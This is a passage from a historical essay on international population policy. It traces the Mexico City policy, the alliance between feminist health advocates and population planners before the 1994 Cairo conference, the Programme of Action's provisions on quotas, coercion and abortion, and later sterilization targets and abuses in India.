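Few population planners objected to the language of individual rights, because it was useful to them. National Security Study Memorandum 200, a secret American study from 1974, advised officials to rebut charges of imperialism by "repeatedly asserting" their concern for each couple's right to choose. Hodgson and Watkins point out that this tactic was dangerous for planners, because a right to decide how many children to have does not depend on whether those decisions help the economy. Anyone who considered the right absolute would have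 to condemn every attempt to influence those decisions, and feminists later based their case on that right.

At first the new language had little effect on the programmes. *Bombast in Bucharest*, a critique by Science for the People, on the American left, accused the "Population Establishment" of conceding that social and economic factors were important and then carrying on as before. Corrêa and Reichmann's *Population and Reproductive Rights*, written for the women's network DAWN just before the Cairo conference, observes that India and China led the resistance at Bucharest, yet both had adopted firm fertility control policies by the end of the 1970s.

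### Abortion opponents against coercion

By the next UN population conference, in Mexico City in August 1984, the United States and the poorer countries had almost swapped positions. Most governments in the developing world now supported family planning, while the American delegation announced that population growth was "neutral as a variable" in development and that free enterprise could support growing numbers of people. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Population Team Has Changed Jerseys in Last Decade* (1994) called the American position an abrupt reversal of decades of policy.

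Presidential policy staff wrote the paper setting out the new position and then asked the State Department for comments, according to the White House memorandum *International Conference on Population* (1984), dated 30 May. The White House's *Revised Draft Statement* (1984), from July, still accepts the "ultimate need to achieve a condition of population equilibrium" and presents the disagreement as one about strategy. Hodgson and Watkins attribute the word "neutral" to the election that November. Ronald Reagan depended on social conservatives, who might have taken any talk of a population crisis as an excuse for abortion.

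American law had prohibited the use of foreign aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning since 1973. The rule announced at Mexico City also required foreign organizations to promise, as a condition of receiving American family planning money, not to perform or promote abortion with money from any other source. Democratic presidents have since rescinded the rule and Republican presidents have restored it, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017), an explainer from KFF, an American health policy organization. KFF (2026) estimates that the rule applied to between $300 million and $500 million of aid under Reagan and the first President Bush, and to $39.8 billion after the Trump administration extended it in 2026.

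The same officials condemned coercion, writing in a White House draft held by the Reagan Library that "we reject compulsion or coercion in family planning programs". In the next sentence they refused to accept abortion as part of family planning. They objected to China's one-child policy on both grounds. In 1985 Congress barred aid to any organization that, in the president's judgment, supported or helped to manage a programme of coerced abortion or involuntary sterilization. The law was named after Jack Kemp and Robert Kasten, two opponents of abortion, and the administration used it to withhold money from the UN's population fund because of the fund's work in China.

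Abortion opponents also helped turn the world against population control. In 1984 they had more power in Washington than feminists did, and they were right about what was happening in China. Some left-wing critics of the population control movement had been badly wrong about China. In 1976 the feminist writer Bonnie Mass, who regarded American population aid as imperialism, held up Chinese "birth planning" as a model because it rested on collective decisions. But the Reagan administration's concern for free choice did not extend to abortion, and its rule took money from clinics that women used for contraception.

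The Reagan administration attacked the aims of both feminists and population planners, but Hodgson and Watkins find that this mostly exposed the differences between them. Many feminists were pleased that the government dropped the talk of a population crisis and that USAID protected its budget by presenting family planning as health care for mothers and children. Population planners had never been keen on abortion, which is a costly and inefficient way to reduce births. They preferred sterilization, IUDs and long-acting hormones. Feminist health groups distrusted these methods because a programme could use them to control women, and in 1978 and 1984 they helped to keep the contraceptive injection Depo-Provera off the American market.

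### The old case loses its force

In 1986 a US National Research Council panel reviewed the evidence for the movement's main economic argument. It concluded that slower population growth would help most developing countries, but that the benefits were smaller and less certain than the movement had claimed. It found little firm evidence that lower birth rates would raise national saving, a step Coale and Hoover's 1958 study of India had relied on. The panel did not go as far as the Reagan administration, which had called population growth "neutral", but its report was still a serious loss for a movement that had sought money and urgent action on the ground that population growth was keeping poor countries poor.

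Birth rates had also fallen. Steven Sinding, who ran USAID's population programme in the 1980s, recalls in *Reflections on the changing nature of the population movement* (2016) that fewer than 10 percent of women of reproductive age in developing regions used contraception in the mid-1960s, and nearly 60 percent by the mid-1990s. He says the average number of children per woman fell from about six to just over 2.5, though UN estimates for developing countries in the mid-1990s are above three. The movement could claim some of the credit, but success made it harder to frighten the public. Higher grain yields had also eased the fear of famine, and the American campaign group Zero Population Growth lost members.

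For forty years, American politicians funded population programmes partly because they thought that crowded, poor countries might turn communist. The end of the Cold War removed that fear, so supporters had to argue that smaller families would be good for people in Asia and Africa. Hodgson and Watkins judge altruism a much weaker basis for funding.

All this weakened the movement mainly in the United States. By 1991, 69 countries had comprehensive population policies, and their governments were paying a growing share of the cost.

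American population groups first sought help from environmentalists. Sharon Camp of the Population Crisis Committee wrote that the 1990s were the last chance to stabilize population "through humane and voluntary measures", and Sinding told Congress that delay could lead governments to "more Draconian" methods. But at the UN's environment conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, women's groups objected to blaming environmental damage on population growth, and the final declaration hardly mentioned it. Environmental organizations did not push the issue because they wanted to keep their allies in poorer countries, who blamed consumption in rich ones. Population planners therefore had to deal with the women's groups directly.

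### The Coalition's strategy

The International Women's Health Coalition had been preparing for such a deal for years, and it owed its start to the population movement. In 1980 the Population Crisis Committee gave a grant to the small American organization that became the Coalition. The organization was to promote early abortion and menstrual regulation in developing countries. In menstrual regulation, a health worker empties the uterus by suction soon after a missed period. A 1983 Coalition brochure still described the group's concerns as women's health and rapid population growth, and did not use the term "reproductive rights".

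Joan Dunlop became the Coalition's president in 1984, with Adrienne Germain as vice-president. Germain had worked for the Ford Foundation and was a visiting associate at the Population Council. Both women knew the people they hoped to persuade. They soon found other funders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Dunlop saw "an historic opening" because AIDS was reviving interest in condoms and attacks from the right were making liberal population planners look for feminist allies.

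Germain set out the plan in a 1987 paper, "Reproductive health and dignity", for an international conference in Nairobi. She proposed to combine services that donors usually funded separately, such as contraception, care in pregnancy and child health. Her list of possible supporters included population professionals who wanted more people to use contraception, and to use it long enough to affect birth rates. Better care would serve both these professionals and the women themselves, because a woman has less reason to give up contraception if the clinic treats her well and lets her change methods when the first one makes her ill.

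The Coalition also took over one of the planners' favourite terms. Demographers used "unmet need" for married women who told survey interviewers that they wanted no more children, or none yet, but who used no contraception, and cited the numbers when they asked for bigger programmes. Germain extended the term to women whom the programmes left out, such as the unmarried. By 1994 Bella Abzug, a former congresswoman who led the Women's Environment and Development Organization, was speaking of the unmet need of billions of people for dignity, jobs, education and health care. This was good politics, but the term now covered most of what any government does, so a health ministry could no longer use it to estimate roughly how many women might want contraceptives.

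In March 1993 the Coalition began to circulate a declaration, "Women's Voices '94", and more than 2,200 people eventually signed it. The signers asked for better and wider family planning services, but also for an end to all coercion, which they said included incentives. They wanted women's health programmes run by women, and laws giving women equal access to education, jobs and credit. Sinding and two organizations with close ties to the population field, Population Action International and the Centre for Development and Population Activities, declined to sign.

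In 1989 the Ford Foundation hired José Barzelatto, a doctor from the World Health Organization, to direct its population work. Within two years he and his colleague Margaret Hempel had made reproductive health the main focus of that work. In April 1993 Hempel told Ford's programme officers that governments would base their policies on the document from the Cairo conference, so the foundation should help people excluded from earlier conferences influence the draft. Ford spent $5.5 million on the conference and its preparations, compared with $1.8 million from the Rockefeller Foundation and $1.5 million from MacArthur, according to figures from the sociologist Perrin Elkind cited by the Rockefeller Archive Center.

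Ford's money is one reason critics later charged that a few rich donors had manufactured the consensus. But feminist activists, many of them working in poorer countries with very little money, had developed most of the ideas before Ford adopted them. Ford made it possible for these activists to attend the meetings where officials settled the text.

Bill Clinton's election also helped them. In January 1993 he lifted Reagan's abortion rule, and he later put Timothy Wirth, a former senator and an environmentalist, in charge of preparing for Cairo. Wirth started out believing that population growth was damaging the planet. Germain and her colleagues spent about a year lobbying him, and by March 1994 he was telling a UN meeting that sustainable development required the "complete empowerment of women".

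### Sinding's arithmetic

Sinding, who had moved from USAID to the World Bank and then the Rockefeller Foundation, was alarmed by the strength of feeling against population programmes. He thought feminists were overreacting to abuses in a few countries, chiefly India and China, but he worried that the quarrel might destroy the coalition behind family planning. He proposed his own settlement in 1992, at the fortieth-anniversary conference of the International Planned Parenthood Federation in New Delhi. Under it, governments would abolish quotas for field workers and communities and try to meet the unmet need for contraception instead.

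He argued that governments would lose nothing by it. If every woman who wanted to delay or stop having children used contraception, birth rates in most countries would fall further than their official targets required.

In a hypothetical country, women have 4.5 children on average, and the government wants to reduce this to 3.5. Forty percent of married women use contraception, and another 20 percent have an unmet need for it. If all of the second group started using it, contraceptive use would rise by 20 percentage points to 60 percent. By a common rule of thumb, each 15-point rise goes with one fewer child per woman, so the average would fall by about 1.3, to 3.2. The government would more than meet its target without setting a quota for anyone.

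Kingsley Davis had earlier objected that couples wanted too many children. Sinding's calculation meets that objection only where couples have come to want smaller families. By 1992 that was true of much of Asia and Latin America, but less so of sub-Saharan Africa.

The calculation also assumes that unmet need is the same as demand. A woman counts as having an unmet need even if she fears the side effects of the pill or her husband forbids it. If only half of the women with an unmet need in the hypothetical country took up contraception, the average would fall to about 3.8 and the government would miss its target. Officials might then be tempted to pressure the other half. Sinding had shown only that quotas were probably unnecessary. A feminist who thought them wrong would want them abolished even in a country where meeting unmet need would not achieve the government's target.

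Even so, this was a large concession for a man who had spent twenty years at USAID. It gave officials who cared about birth rates a reason of their own to drop quotas. Many people in the field accepted the proposal, but by 1993, Sinding recalls, the women's health advocates "had the bit firmly between their teeth" and wanted a complete break with the old movement. (He came to regret some of what followed.)

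### The feminists who refused

Other feminists wanted no settlement. In January 1994 the Coalition used Ford money to bring more than 200 women to Rio de Janeiro for five days to agree on a strategy for Cairo. They wrote in their final statement that many participants "opposed population policies as being inherently coercive". The Sudanese doctor Nahid Toubia, who was there, remembered only one counted vote, in which a majority held that a feminist programme should not include a population policy because any such policy means controlling women's bodies.

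Their reasoning applies even to programs that don't use police or locked clinics. A population policy starts with a number the government wants and treats women's decisions as the way to reach it. The officials responsible for that number don't need to pressure women who already want small families, but they have a reason to pressure those who don't, whatever rights they have promised to respect.

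Some opponents went further and saw the language of rights as a trick. The Bangladeshi activist Farida Akhter called reproductive rights "nothing but the slogan for population control in disguise" and thought all population control was eugenic and racist. A coalition of American women of colour compared the new concern about overpopulation with the old eugenic demand for more children from the "fit". Betsy Hartmann, an American critic of population programmes, wrote in 1990 that the population establishment would call for educating girls because that might lower birth rates, but not for land reform or debt cancellation.

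Marge Berer, who edited the journal *Reproductive Health Matters*, gave the best reply on behalf of the feminists who joined the alliance. In 1991 she urged women's health activists to admit that the world could not support unlimited numbers of people, and to insist that population policies be judged by whether they served women. Governments were going to have such policies whether or not feminists approved. If feminists stayed away, demographers and finance ministers would write the policies, and the Vatican would contest them for reasons that had nothing to do with women's freedom.

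Corrêa and Reichmann show that support could come with conditions. The DAWN network held regional meetings in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, and its members backed the draft for the Cairo conference. But they argued that better clinics were far from enough, because lenders were making governments cut social spending, and a woman could not decide freely about having children if she had no income and the nearest health centre had closed. Another reason they joined was their fear that religious conservatives would destroy a still fragile agreement.

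The opponents were right that a numerical goal gives officials a motive to pressure people, and in India such pressure had led to coercion. But a government with a goal will not necessarily act on that motive, because courts, newspapers and a rule against quotas can restrain it. The women at Rio did not settle this disagreement, but they agreed to work within the conference's procedures and to present a common position at the last preparatory meeting.

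### A bargain between unequal partners

Both sides could accept the position that came out of these negotiations, mainly because of how its argument was arranged. Ruth Dixon-Mueller, Gita Sen, Germain and others agreed that the world's population should eventually stop growing, but denied that this justified compulsion. They defended access to contraception as a human right rather than as an aid to economic growth. They also argued that birth rates would stay low only if women gained more power over their lives. Population planners could support giving women that power as a way to keep birth rates low, while feminists could see it as the whole purpose.

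The gains were more obvious for feminists, because population agencies already had the budgets, clinics and staff that a women's health movement would have needed decades to build. In return, feminists accepted a goal that most of them did not care about. Germain said in 1994 that probably the great majority of her constituency did not think population was a problem. Feminists were also in an awkward political position, because they had to sound worried about population growth to keep their funding but unworried to keep their more radical friends.

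The planners gave up their targets and incentives, and agreed to add health services that would multiply the cost of their programmes. If feminists took reproductive freedom literally, planners could hardly even advertise small families. In return, the planners gained a large and active constituency that included people who had been attacking them. They also got a justification that economists could not overturn, because educating girls and treating infections are worth doing whatever happens to the birth rate. Some planners may simply have been afraid of being called sexist.

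Hodgson and Watkins doubted that the new alliance could last. They compared it with two earlier ones, Sanger's with the eugenicists in the 1920s and the one between planned parenthood groups and population experts after 1945. Both lasted more than a decade, and in both the partners shared some basic beliefs, wanted the same change in the population, and could see what they gained. Hodgson and Watkins found no shared beliefs in the new alliance and thought its common goals "fabricated" and its mutual benefit suspect. Abzug had publicly asked at a preparatory meeting in April 1994 whether the promises to women were "just more carrots".

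Hodgson and Watkins called the alliance "a fragile one, unlikely to endure any change in circumstance". They thought its weakest part was the factual claim that held the two sides together, that lasting low birth rates require equality for women. Demographers knew of many countries where birth rates had fallen without it. If that happened again, planners would have no reason to keep paying for equality, and if equality came slowly, they would be tempted to look for a quicker way to lower birth rates.

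They were writing in 1997, after Congress had cut the family planning budget in a fight over abortion, and they had studied only the American movements. Their test may also be too strict, because an alliance that breaks up can leave behind an agreement that governments, foundations and clinics keep using, and the Coalition had aimed from the start to change the policies of states.

Hodgson and Watkins saw one way for the alliance to survive. Many governments in poorer countries still wanted lower birth rates, and donors now wanted to pay for women's health. Officials might be able to keep donors' funding by renaming their family planning programmes "reproductive health programs".

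## What governments agreed at Cairo in 1994

Between 5 and 13 September 1994, delegates at Cairo negotiated a Programme of Action in sixteen chapters, covering subjects from migration to old age as well as contraception. To meet its terms, a government had to do more than rename its family planning programme. The text, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1995), sets strict standards for how health workers should treat people, but much looser limits on what a government may hope to gain from people's decisions.

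### Rights and quotas

Principle 4, one of fifteen in the Programme, makes equality for women and "women's ability to control their own fertility" the cornerstones of population programmes. A population planner of the 1960s would have made a lower birth rate the cornerstone. The rule against coercion is in a separate principle, Principle 8, which says reproductive health care should be available "without any form of coercion". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–13 September 1994* (1994), China suggested this phrase while asking delegates to delete a reference to specific forms of coercion. China still had its one-child policy, and a general ban was probably easier for it to accept than a list that critics could compare with its officials' actions.

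Paragraph 7.2 defines reproductive health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being" in everything to do with the reproductive system. People should be able to have "a satisfying and safe sex life", to have children, and to decide "if, when and how often to do so". This definition covers pregnancy care and treatment for infertility and sexually transmitted diseases as well as contraception, so a clinic that only inserted IUDs would fall short of it. It also equally protects women who want five children and women who want none.

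Paragraph 7.3 sets out reproductive rights, much of which earlier conferences had already agreed. A UN human rights conference recognized in 1968 that parents had a right to decide the number and spacing of their children. Governments meeting at Bucharest in 1974 extended the right to "all couples and individuals" and added a right to the information, education and means to exercise it. They reaffirmed the "full validity" of the 1974 principles at Mexico City in 1984. At Cairo they added the timing of births, a right to the highest standard of sexual and reproductive health, and a right to make decisions about reproduction "free of discrimination, coercion and violence".

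The governments also kept the 1974 reminder of people's "responsibilities towards the community". A government that considers small families a civic duty can still quote that line in its advertising, although the words about coercion should stop it from going further.

Paragraph 7.12 was the bigger change. According to a United Nations summary, the 1974 plan had asked countries to respect the right to decide "regardless of their over-all demographic goals". But the plan had left governments free to set quotas for health workers. At Cairo, governments agreed that coercion "has no part to play" in family planning and that they would not impose demographic goals on providers "in the form of targets or quotas for the recruitment of clients".

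Under this rule a government may still plan to reduce the average number of children per woman from five to four, and build schools and clinics to do so. But it should not tell a nurse to bring in fifty women a year. If governments kept to the rule, a national birth-rate goal could no longer threaten a health worker's pay. The delegates also took up Steven Sinding's proposal that governments define their family planning goals by unmet need. They estimated that about 120 million more women would use modern contraception if they had better information, affordable services and more support from their partners and families.

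Delegates were gentler about incentives. "Women's Voices '94" had called for an end to them, but paragraph 7.22 only encourages governments to put "most of their efforts" into education and voluntary measures instead. The objection in paragraph 7.12 is mainly practical, because it rests on the finding that most such schemes had "only marginal impact on fertility" and some had backfired. An official who believed a scheme worked could reject that objection.

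### Slower growth as a benefit

The delegates also kept the older aim of slowing population growth. In paragraph 3.14 they wrote that slower growth had "in many countries bought more time to adjust" to later increases, and had made those countries better able to reduce poverty and repair the environment. They added that reaching a stable level of fertility even ten years sooner could considerably improve the quality of life. This claim is more cautious than Coale and Hoover's forecast for India, because the delegates did not quantify the gain. It is close to the National Research Council panel's 1986 conclusion.

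Paragraph 3.16 is milder still, mentioning only a "balance between population and available resources" without adding that fewer people would improve it. It also makes an end to discrimination against women a "prerequisite" for achieving that balance, ending poverty and providing good health services. Here equality is a means to other goals, whereas in chapter IV the delegates called the empowerment of women an end in itself.

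Other passages address population growth more directly. The objective in paragraph 6.3 is to "facilitate the demographic transition as soon as possible" in countries whose birth and death rates are out of line with their social, economic and environmental goals, "while fully respecting human rights". The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. In the preamble, delegates wrote that an early end to world population growth would make a "crucial contribution" to sustainable development. They also predicted that the Programme, if governments carried it out, would keep the world's population below the UN's medium projection of 9.8 billion for 2050.

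That was a forecast, and no country received a number to aim for. A later paper from UNFPA, the UN's population fund, described the agreement as about "human beings, rather than human numbers". This is a fair statement of priorities, but someone who had not read the Programme could think it left the numbers out.

### The fight over abortion

The Vatican, which takes part in UN conferences as the Holy See, had refused to join the agreements of 1974 and 1984. At Cairo it opposed any wording that might imply acceptance of abortion. Malta, Argentina, Ecuador and several Central American governments took similar positions. Some Muslim governments were closer to the Vatican on sex outside marriage than on abortion, which Islamic law permits in some circumstances.

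Many of the arguments were about single words. A draft of paragraph 7.2 recognized a right to methods of "fertility regulation". Delegates asked the World Health Organization (WHO) what the term meant, and it confirmed that its working definition included the interruption of unwanted pregnancies. The delegates settled on methods "for regulation of fertility which are not against the law". The reworded phrase avoided the WHO's term, and "which are not against the law" left each country's abortion law as it was.

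More than 70 delegates spoke in the debate on paragraph 7.3. Many from Central America and the Muslim world wanted to delete the word "individuals", because it could give rights to unmarried people. Zimbabwe's delegate replied that deleting it would remove the individual's right to remain celibate, and doubted that the Vatican would welcome that. The word stayed, partly because governments had already accepted it in 1974.

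The argument about abortion itself began on 6 September, over a text that the European Union had proposed in April. Norway, the United States and South Africa preferred an earlier version but were willing to give it up. The hardest phrase to agree on was "legal abortion". Guatemala's delegate compared it to legal robbery or legal rape, while Zambia's called it the "rock bottom" of what his government could accept. Barbados, supported by the United States and Kenya, wanted governments to stop using punitive measures. A small group chaired by Pakistan produced a compromise two days later. Delegates negotiated this paragraph in all six official UN languages because of complaints about translation, although English was the official language for the rest of the Programme.

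Paragraph 8.25 rules out promoting abortion as a method of family planning, as governments had done at Mexico City. It urges governments to treat unsafe abortion as "a major public health concern" and to reduce the need for abortion through better contraception. Under the paragraph, only national or local lawmakers can change the place of abortion in a health system. Where abortion "is not against the law, such abortion should be safe". Women should have good care for complications "in all cases", including women who have broken the law.

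The Vatican and its allies kept any right to abortion out of the agreement, though Vice-President Al Gore had said that the United States was not seeking one. The proposal on punishment disappeared too, but returned in a weaker form at the UN women's conference in Beijing a year later. The clause on safety still applied in most countries. By the delegates' figures, about 90 percent of countries allowed abortion at least to save a woman's life, so some women in all of those countries had a legal claim to an abortion, which their governments had now agreed should be safe.

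The Vatican joined the consensus "in an incomplete, or partial manner". It accepted the principles and the chapters on development, women's equality, the family and migration, but rejected those on reproductive rights and health. It complained that governments had, for the first time, recognized abortion as part of population policy and primary health care. This was largely correct, since paragraph 7.6 lists abortion among primary health care services, within the limits set by paragraph 8.25. In the same statement, the Vatican praised the document for its "affirmations against all forms of coercion in population policies".

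The familiar figure of 179 governments, which includes the Vatican, matches the number of states listed in the conference's report on credentials. Delegations did not vote on the Programme. The chapter on reproductive rights alone drew comments or reservations from fifteen delegations, several of which said they would interpret it according to Islamic law.

### Legal weight and cost

The Programme is a set of recommendations that bound no government, and delegates stated in the preamble that it created no new human rights. The introduction to the principles makes carrying it out "the sovereign right of each country", consistent with national laws, development priorities and religious values. The same sentence requires conformity with universally recognized human rights. Delegates argued over this sentence until the last day of negotiations. At the closing session, Fred Sai, the Ghanaian doctor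 who chaired the talks, reassured doubtful governments that they did not have to implement anything contrary to their laws and religious values. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of this remark, he did not mention the human rights condition.

Governments agreed to report on their progress, and the UN General Assembly was to review it regularly. They set up no court or committee to hear a woman's complaint that a clinic had sterilized her against her will. Paragraph 7.17 urges governments to detect and prevent abuses "by family-planning managers and providers". That might help against a clinic that was breaking its own country's rules. But during India's Emergency, the government itself had pressured people to be sterilized, so it would have been monitoring its own abuses.

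The UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women did bind the states that had ratified it to respect a similar right to decide the number and spacing of one's children. But individuals could not complain to the convention's committee until a further agreement came into force in 2000.

The Programme also came with a budget. Experts estimated that reproductive health and population programmes in developing countries and the former communist states would cost $17 billion in 2000, rising to $21.7 billion in 2015. Donors were to provide about a third, or $5.7 billion in 2000, and the countries themselves would pay the rest. Delegates questioned how the conference secretariat had arrived at the costs, and agreed that someone should review them later. The estimate for 2000 had four parts:

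| Part of the programme | Estimated cost in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Family planning | $10.2 billion |
| Other reproductive health services | $5.0 billion |
| Prevention of HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | $1.3 billion |
| Research, data and policy analysis | $0.5 billion |

Family planning made up 60 percent of the $17 billion total, a large share for an agreement that was supposed to go beyond it. The share is somewhat misleading because the experts included the cost of delivering other reproductive health services. More importantly, the budget left out emergency care in childbirth, girls' education and programmes to improve the status of women. Delegates wrote that all of these would need additional money but did not estimate how much. Donors could therefore pay their full third of the total without spending anything on the wider equality that Principle 4 calls a cornerstone.

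### Verdicts at the time

Nafis Sadik, who ran both the conference and UNFPA, called the Programme a "quantum leap" in population policy. The Center for Reproductive Law & Policy, an American legal organization, called the conference "a watershed event" in its briefing *The Cairo Conference*, saying governments had agreed there to put women at the centre of population discussions. Both had good reason to celebrate, because governments had rejected quotas and adopted a definition of health that did not depend on the birth rate.

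Other feminists were less satisfied. Senderowicz and Nandagiri (2025) write in *Thirty years of 'strange bedmates'* that the American political theorist Rosalind Petchesky found an "almost feminist vision" of equality and reproductive rights in the Programme. But she thought the delegates had made that vision impossible to achieve by placing it inside a "mainstream model of development".

Several paragraphs support Petchesky. Delegates recommended the "selective use of user fees", a larger role for private companies and other ways for health services to recover their costs. They asked for structural adjustment programmes, the spending cuts and market reforms that lenders demanded from indebted countries, to be "responsive to social and environmental concerns", but did not ask lenders to stop demanding them. However, they also called for debt relief and said that fees must not keep people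 away from services. Governments under pressure to cut spending had little reason to put access before collecting fees.

Betsy Hartmann warned that unless governments tackled inequality, the Cairo compromises would become a respectable cover for the old aim of reducing births among the poor. The geographer Seamus Grimes similarly argued in 1998 that the ideology of population control had continued under the language of reproductive rights. "Cover" is a poor description of the Programme itself, because delegates stated the aim openly in paragraphs 3.14 and 6.3. But Hartmann was also warning about how governments and donors would use the agreement, which its wording cannot show.

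### The dispute today

Brown and Hardee (2024) argue in *Can the International Conference on Population and Development Programme of Action* that governments at Cairo joined human rights to concern about population, but people later remembered only the rights. Thirty years later, many people in global health remember Cairo as the moment when family planning stopped being about population, which Brown and Hardee consider a misreading. They point out that only one of the Programme of Action's sixteen chapters is specifically about reproductive rights and reproductive health, and that paragraph 7.12 calls demographic goals a legitimate part of government strategy. They also cite a review of 15 population policies that national and regional governments in Africa and Asia adopted after the conference. All 15 aimed to lower fertility and included the Cairo commitments on women's rights and health.

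Brown and Hardee want people to be able to discuss population without suspicion again, and think the Programme could bring the two sides together. Senderowicz and Nandagiri also read the Programme as combining rights and population concerns, but they see that as the problem. They argue that once feminists had accepted lower fertility as a reason for voluntary family planning programmes, "population control logics" could flourish in these programmes, in language borrowed from feminists.

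Brown and Hardee are right about what governments agreed, since paragraph 6.3 is enough to show that slower population growth was still an objective. Their count of chapters is weak evidence, because several of the other chapters deal with subjects such as migration and education.

Senderowicz and Nandagiri make the same point from paragraph 3.14, though less carefully. They omit the words "in many countries", which turns a statement about what had happened in some places into a claim about countries in general. They also report a complaint that the conference failed to connect environmental damage with unchecked consumption, but delegates wrote that "unsustainable patterns of production and consumption" were largely responsible for problems such as climate change. The delegates also asked developed countries to take the lead in changing these patterns.

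Their criticism that the Programme was silent about racism and colonialism is stronger. Delegates condemned racial discrimination in general terms. But in paragraph 7.12, on earlier population policies, they wrote only that many governments had "experimented" with incentives and disincentives. They did not mention eugenics or name any government that had sterilized people by force.

The two papers differ most on whether a government can want fewer births without passing the pressure on to the people who run its clinics, and neither position can be proved from the text. Brown and Hardee rely on the rule against imposing quotas on providers, which would have forbidden much of what Indian officials did in 1976. Senderowicz and Nandagiri doubt that a programme can pursue both population goals and women's freedom, even when nobody sets a quota.

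The wording leaves room for their doubt because paragraph 7.12 tells governments to base goals on unmet need. Using Sinding's calculation, a health ministry can convert unmet need into a national number of new contraceptive users. An official could announce that number without breaking the rule, but could not divide it among clinics as a quota.

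## Targets and sterilization after 1994 in India and Peru

Governments quickly adopted the language of the 1994 Cairo conference but kept most of their demographic aims, as the 15 African and Asian policies cited by Brown and Hardee show. Some governments also consulted more widely than before. Kenya adopted its first population policy in 1967, when governments usually left the subject to technical experts. It wrote its 2012 policy with broad public participation and won an award for the process.

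In United Nations surveys from 2015 to 2019, 69 of 197 governments had policies to lower fertility, 55 had policies to raise it and 19 wanted to keep it where it was. The other 54 had no official policy. Two decades after the Cairo agreement, nearly three-quarters of governments were trying to influence how many children people had, which the agreement allows. Brown and Hardee did not look at how officials carried out the policies, so their review cannot show whether the rule against quotas had any effect.

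In 1996 India's central government abolished the targets it had used for three decades. That same year, Peru's government began setting targets for sterilization, which it had legalized as a contraceptive method only in September 1995.

### India drops its national targets

By the early 1990s, Indian officials had their own reasons to give up targets. Health workers had met their quotas by inventing IUD users, so the government's figures were well above what surveys found. In 1994 an expert committee led by the agricultural scientist M. S. Swaminathan recommended ending targets for contraceptive methods, and the World Bank gave similar advice the next year. The health ministry tried this in Kerala, Tamil Nadu and some districts elsewhere, then extended it nationwide in April 1996.

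The new system, which the ministry soon named the community needs assessment approach, reversed the direction of planning. A nurse would ask the couples in her villages what they wanted and add up their answers. District officials would use the nurses' totals to order supplies, and states would build their budgets from the district plans. If 30 people in a nurse's area wanted sterilization, she would plan for 30 operations and have no reason to look for another 20. In 1997 the government also merged family planning into a wider Reproductive and Child Health Programme, which included pregnancy care and treatment for infections.

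Sterilizations fell by roughly a tenth in the first year and then mostly recovered. Some managers complained that their staff took "target-free" to mean "work-free", and many managers went back to setting numerical targets for them. State plans came to include an "expected level of achievement" for each method. This is in principle a forecast, but it becomes a quota if nurses get into trouble for missing it. In 2012 more than 50 health workers in Gujarat told Human Rights Watch that their superiors gave them individual yearly targets, mostly for female sterilization, and threatened to cut their pay or dismiss them.

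In its National Population Policy of 2000, India's central government promised informed choice and no targets, but it also aimed to lower fertility to replacement level by 2010. A district officer could reasonably conclude that his superiors still cared about the number of sterilizations.

### Payments and two-child rules

At Cairo, governments had discouraged incentives but not banned them, and India kept them. From 2014, in states with high birth rates, the central government paid a woman 1,400 rupees for being sterilized and paid 200 rupees to the health worker who brought her in. Officials described the woman's payment as compensation for lost wages, which is reasonable for a labourer who has to rest after surgery, but the health worker's fee gave her a reason to recommend sterilization over contraceptive pills. Some districts also offered prizes. In 2011, officials in Jhunjhunu, Rajasthan,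 ran a lottery for people who agreed to sterilization, with a small car as the top prize.

Several states also penalized larger families. From the early 1990s Rajasthan, Haryana, Andhra Pradesh and others barred people who had a third child from sitting on village councils. The Supreme Court upheld Haryana's law in *Javed v. State of Haryana* (2003). The judges held that nobody had a fundamental right to stand for a council and that slower population growth was in the national interest.

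Nirmala Buch, a former civil servant, studied the two-child limits for council members in five Indian states and found that some men had deserted their wives, and some families had given children away, to keep a council seat. The economists S. Anukriti and Abhishek Chakravarti found that the limits reduced births. But among upper-caste families whose first child was a girl, the proportion of boys among later children rose. This suggests that some couples who felt limited to two children used sex-selective abortion to ensure that one was a son.

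Haryana and several other states soon repealed their rules. Andhra Pradesh followed in 2024, by which time its leaders worried that people were having too few children.

The Cairo agreement did influence one later decision in India. A lawyer from the governing party asked the Supreme Court to order population control measures, including a two-child rule, for the whole country. In December 2020 the health ministry told the Court that it opposed compulsion. It pointed out that India had signed up to the Cairo Programme of Action, which opposed coercion in family planning, and that coercion elsewhere had backfired. The ministry had its own reasons to resist, since fertility was already close to replacement level, but the agreement, though non-binding, helped it argue against a demand from its own political side.

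### The sterilization camps in court

On 8 November 2014, the surgeon R. K. Gupta sterilized 83 women within a few hours at a camp in a disused private hospital in Bilaspur district, Chhattisgarh. Government standards allowed 30 operations a day. Earlier that year, the state had honoured him for performing 50,000 sterilizations. At least 13 women died after being sterilized at this camp or at another held nearby two days later. The state government blamed contaminated antibiotic pills, while early autopsies pointed to infection. Contaminated pills could have killed patients at any clinic, but Gupta had broken the rules on safe surgery whatever the cause of death.

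The Supreme Court was already considering a petition from Devika Biswas, a health activist from Bihar, about an earlier camp at which a surgeon operated on 53 women in two hours in January 2012. He worked in a school by torchlight, using desks as operating tables. Government figures showed 363 deaths linked to sterilization between 2010 and 2013.

In *Devika Biswas v. Union of India* (September 2016), India's Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to life includes reproductive rights. It told the central government to end sterilization camps within three years and told the states to make sure that nobody set targets. The judges rejected the central government's argument that health was a matter for the states, saying it could not fund a national campaign and then disclaim responsibility for it. They also warned that informal targets and payments most affect people whose poverty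 leaves them no meaningful choice.

The Court's 2016 ruling went further than the Cairo text, since the judges questioned payments as well as quotas and could issue orders. But the Court had ordered consent checks and lists of approved surgeons in 2005, and officials had not enforced them at Bilaspur. The 2016 ruling also had mixed results. In February 2020, Madhya Pradesh's health authorities told male health workers to bring in at least one man for sterilization or lose pay, and possibly their jobs. The state withdrew the order within days of the first press reports. In November 2022, women in Khagaria, Bihar, said that surgeons had sterilized them without anaesthetic.

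Female sterilization is still India's main method of contraception. In the 2019–21 national survey, two-thirds of married women aged 15 to 49 relied on some form of contraception, and 38 percent had been sterilized, which made up more than half of all contraceptive use. Condoms came next, used by under 10 percent of these women, followed by the pill at 5 percent. Only 0.3 percent relied on a partner's vasectomy.

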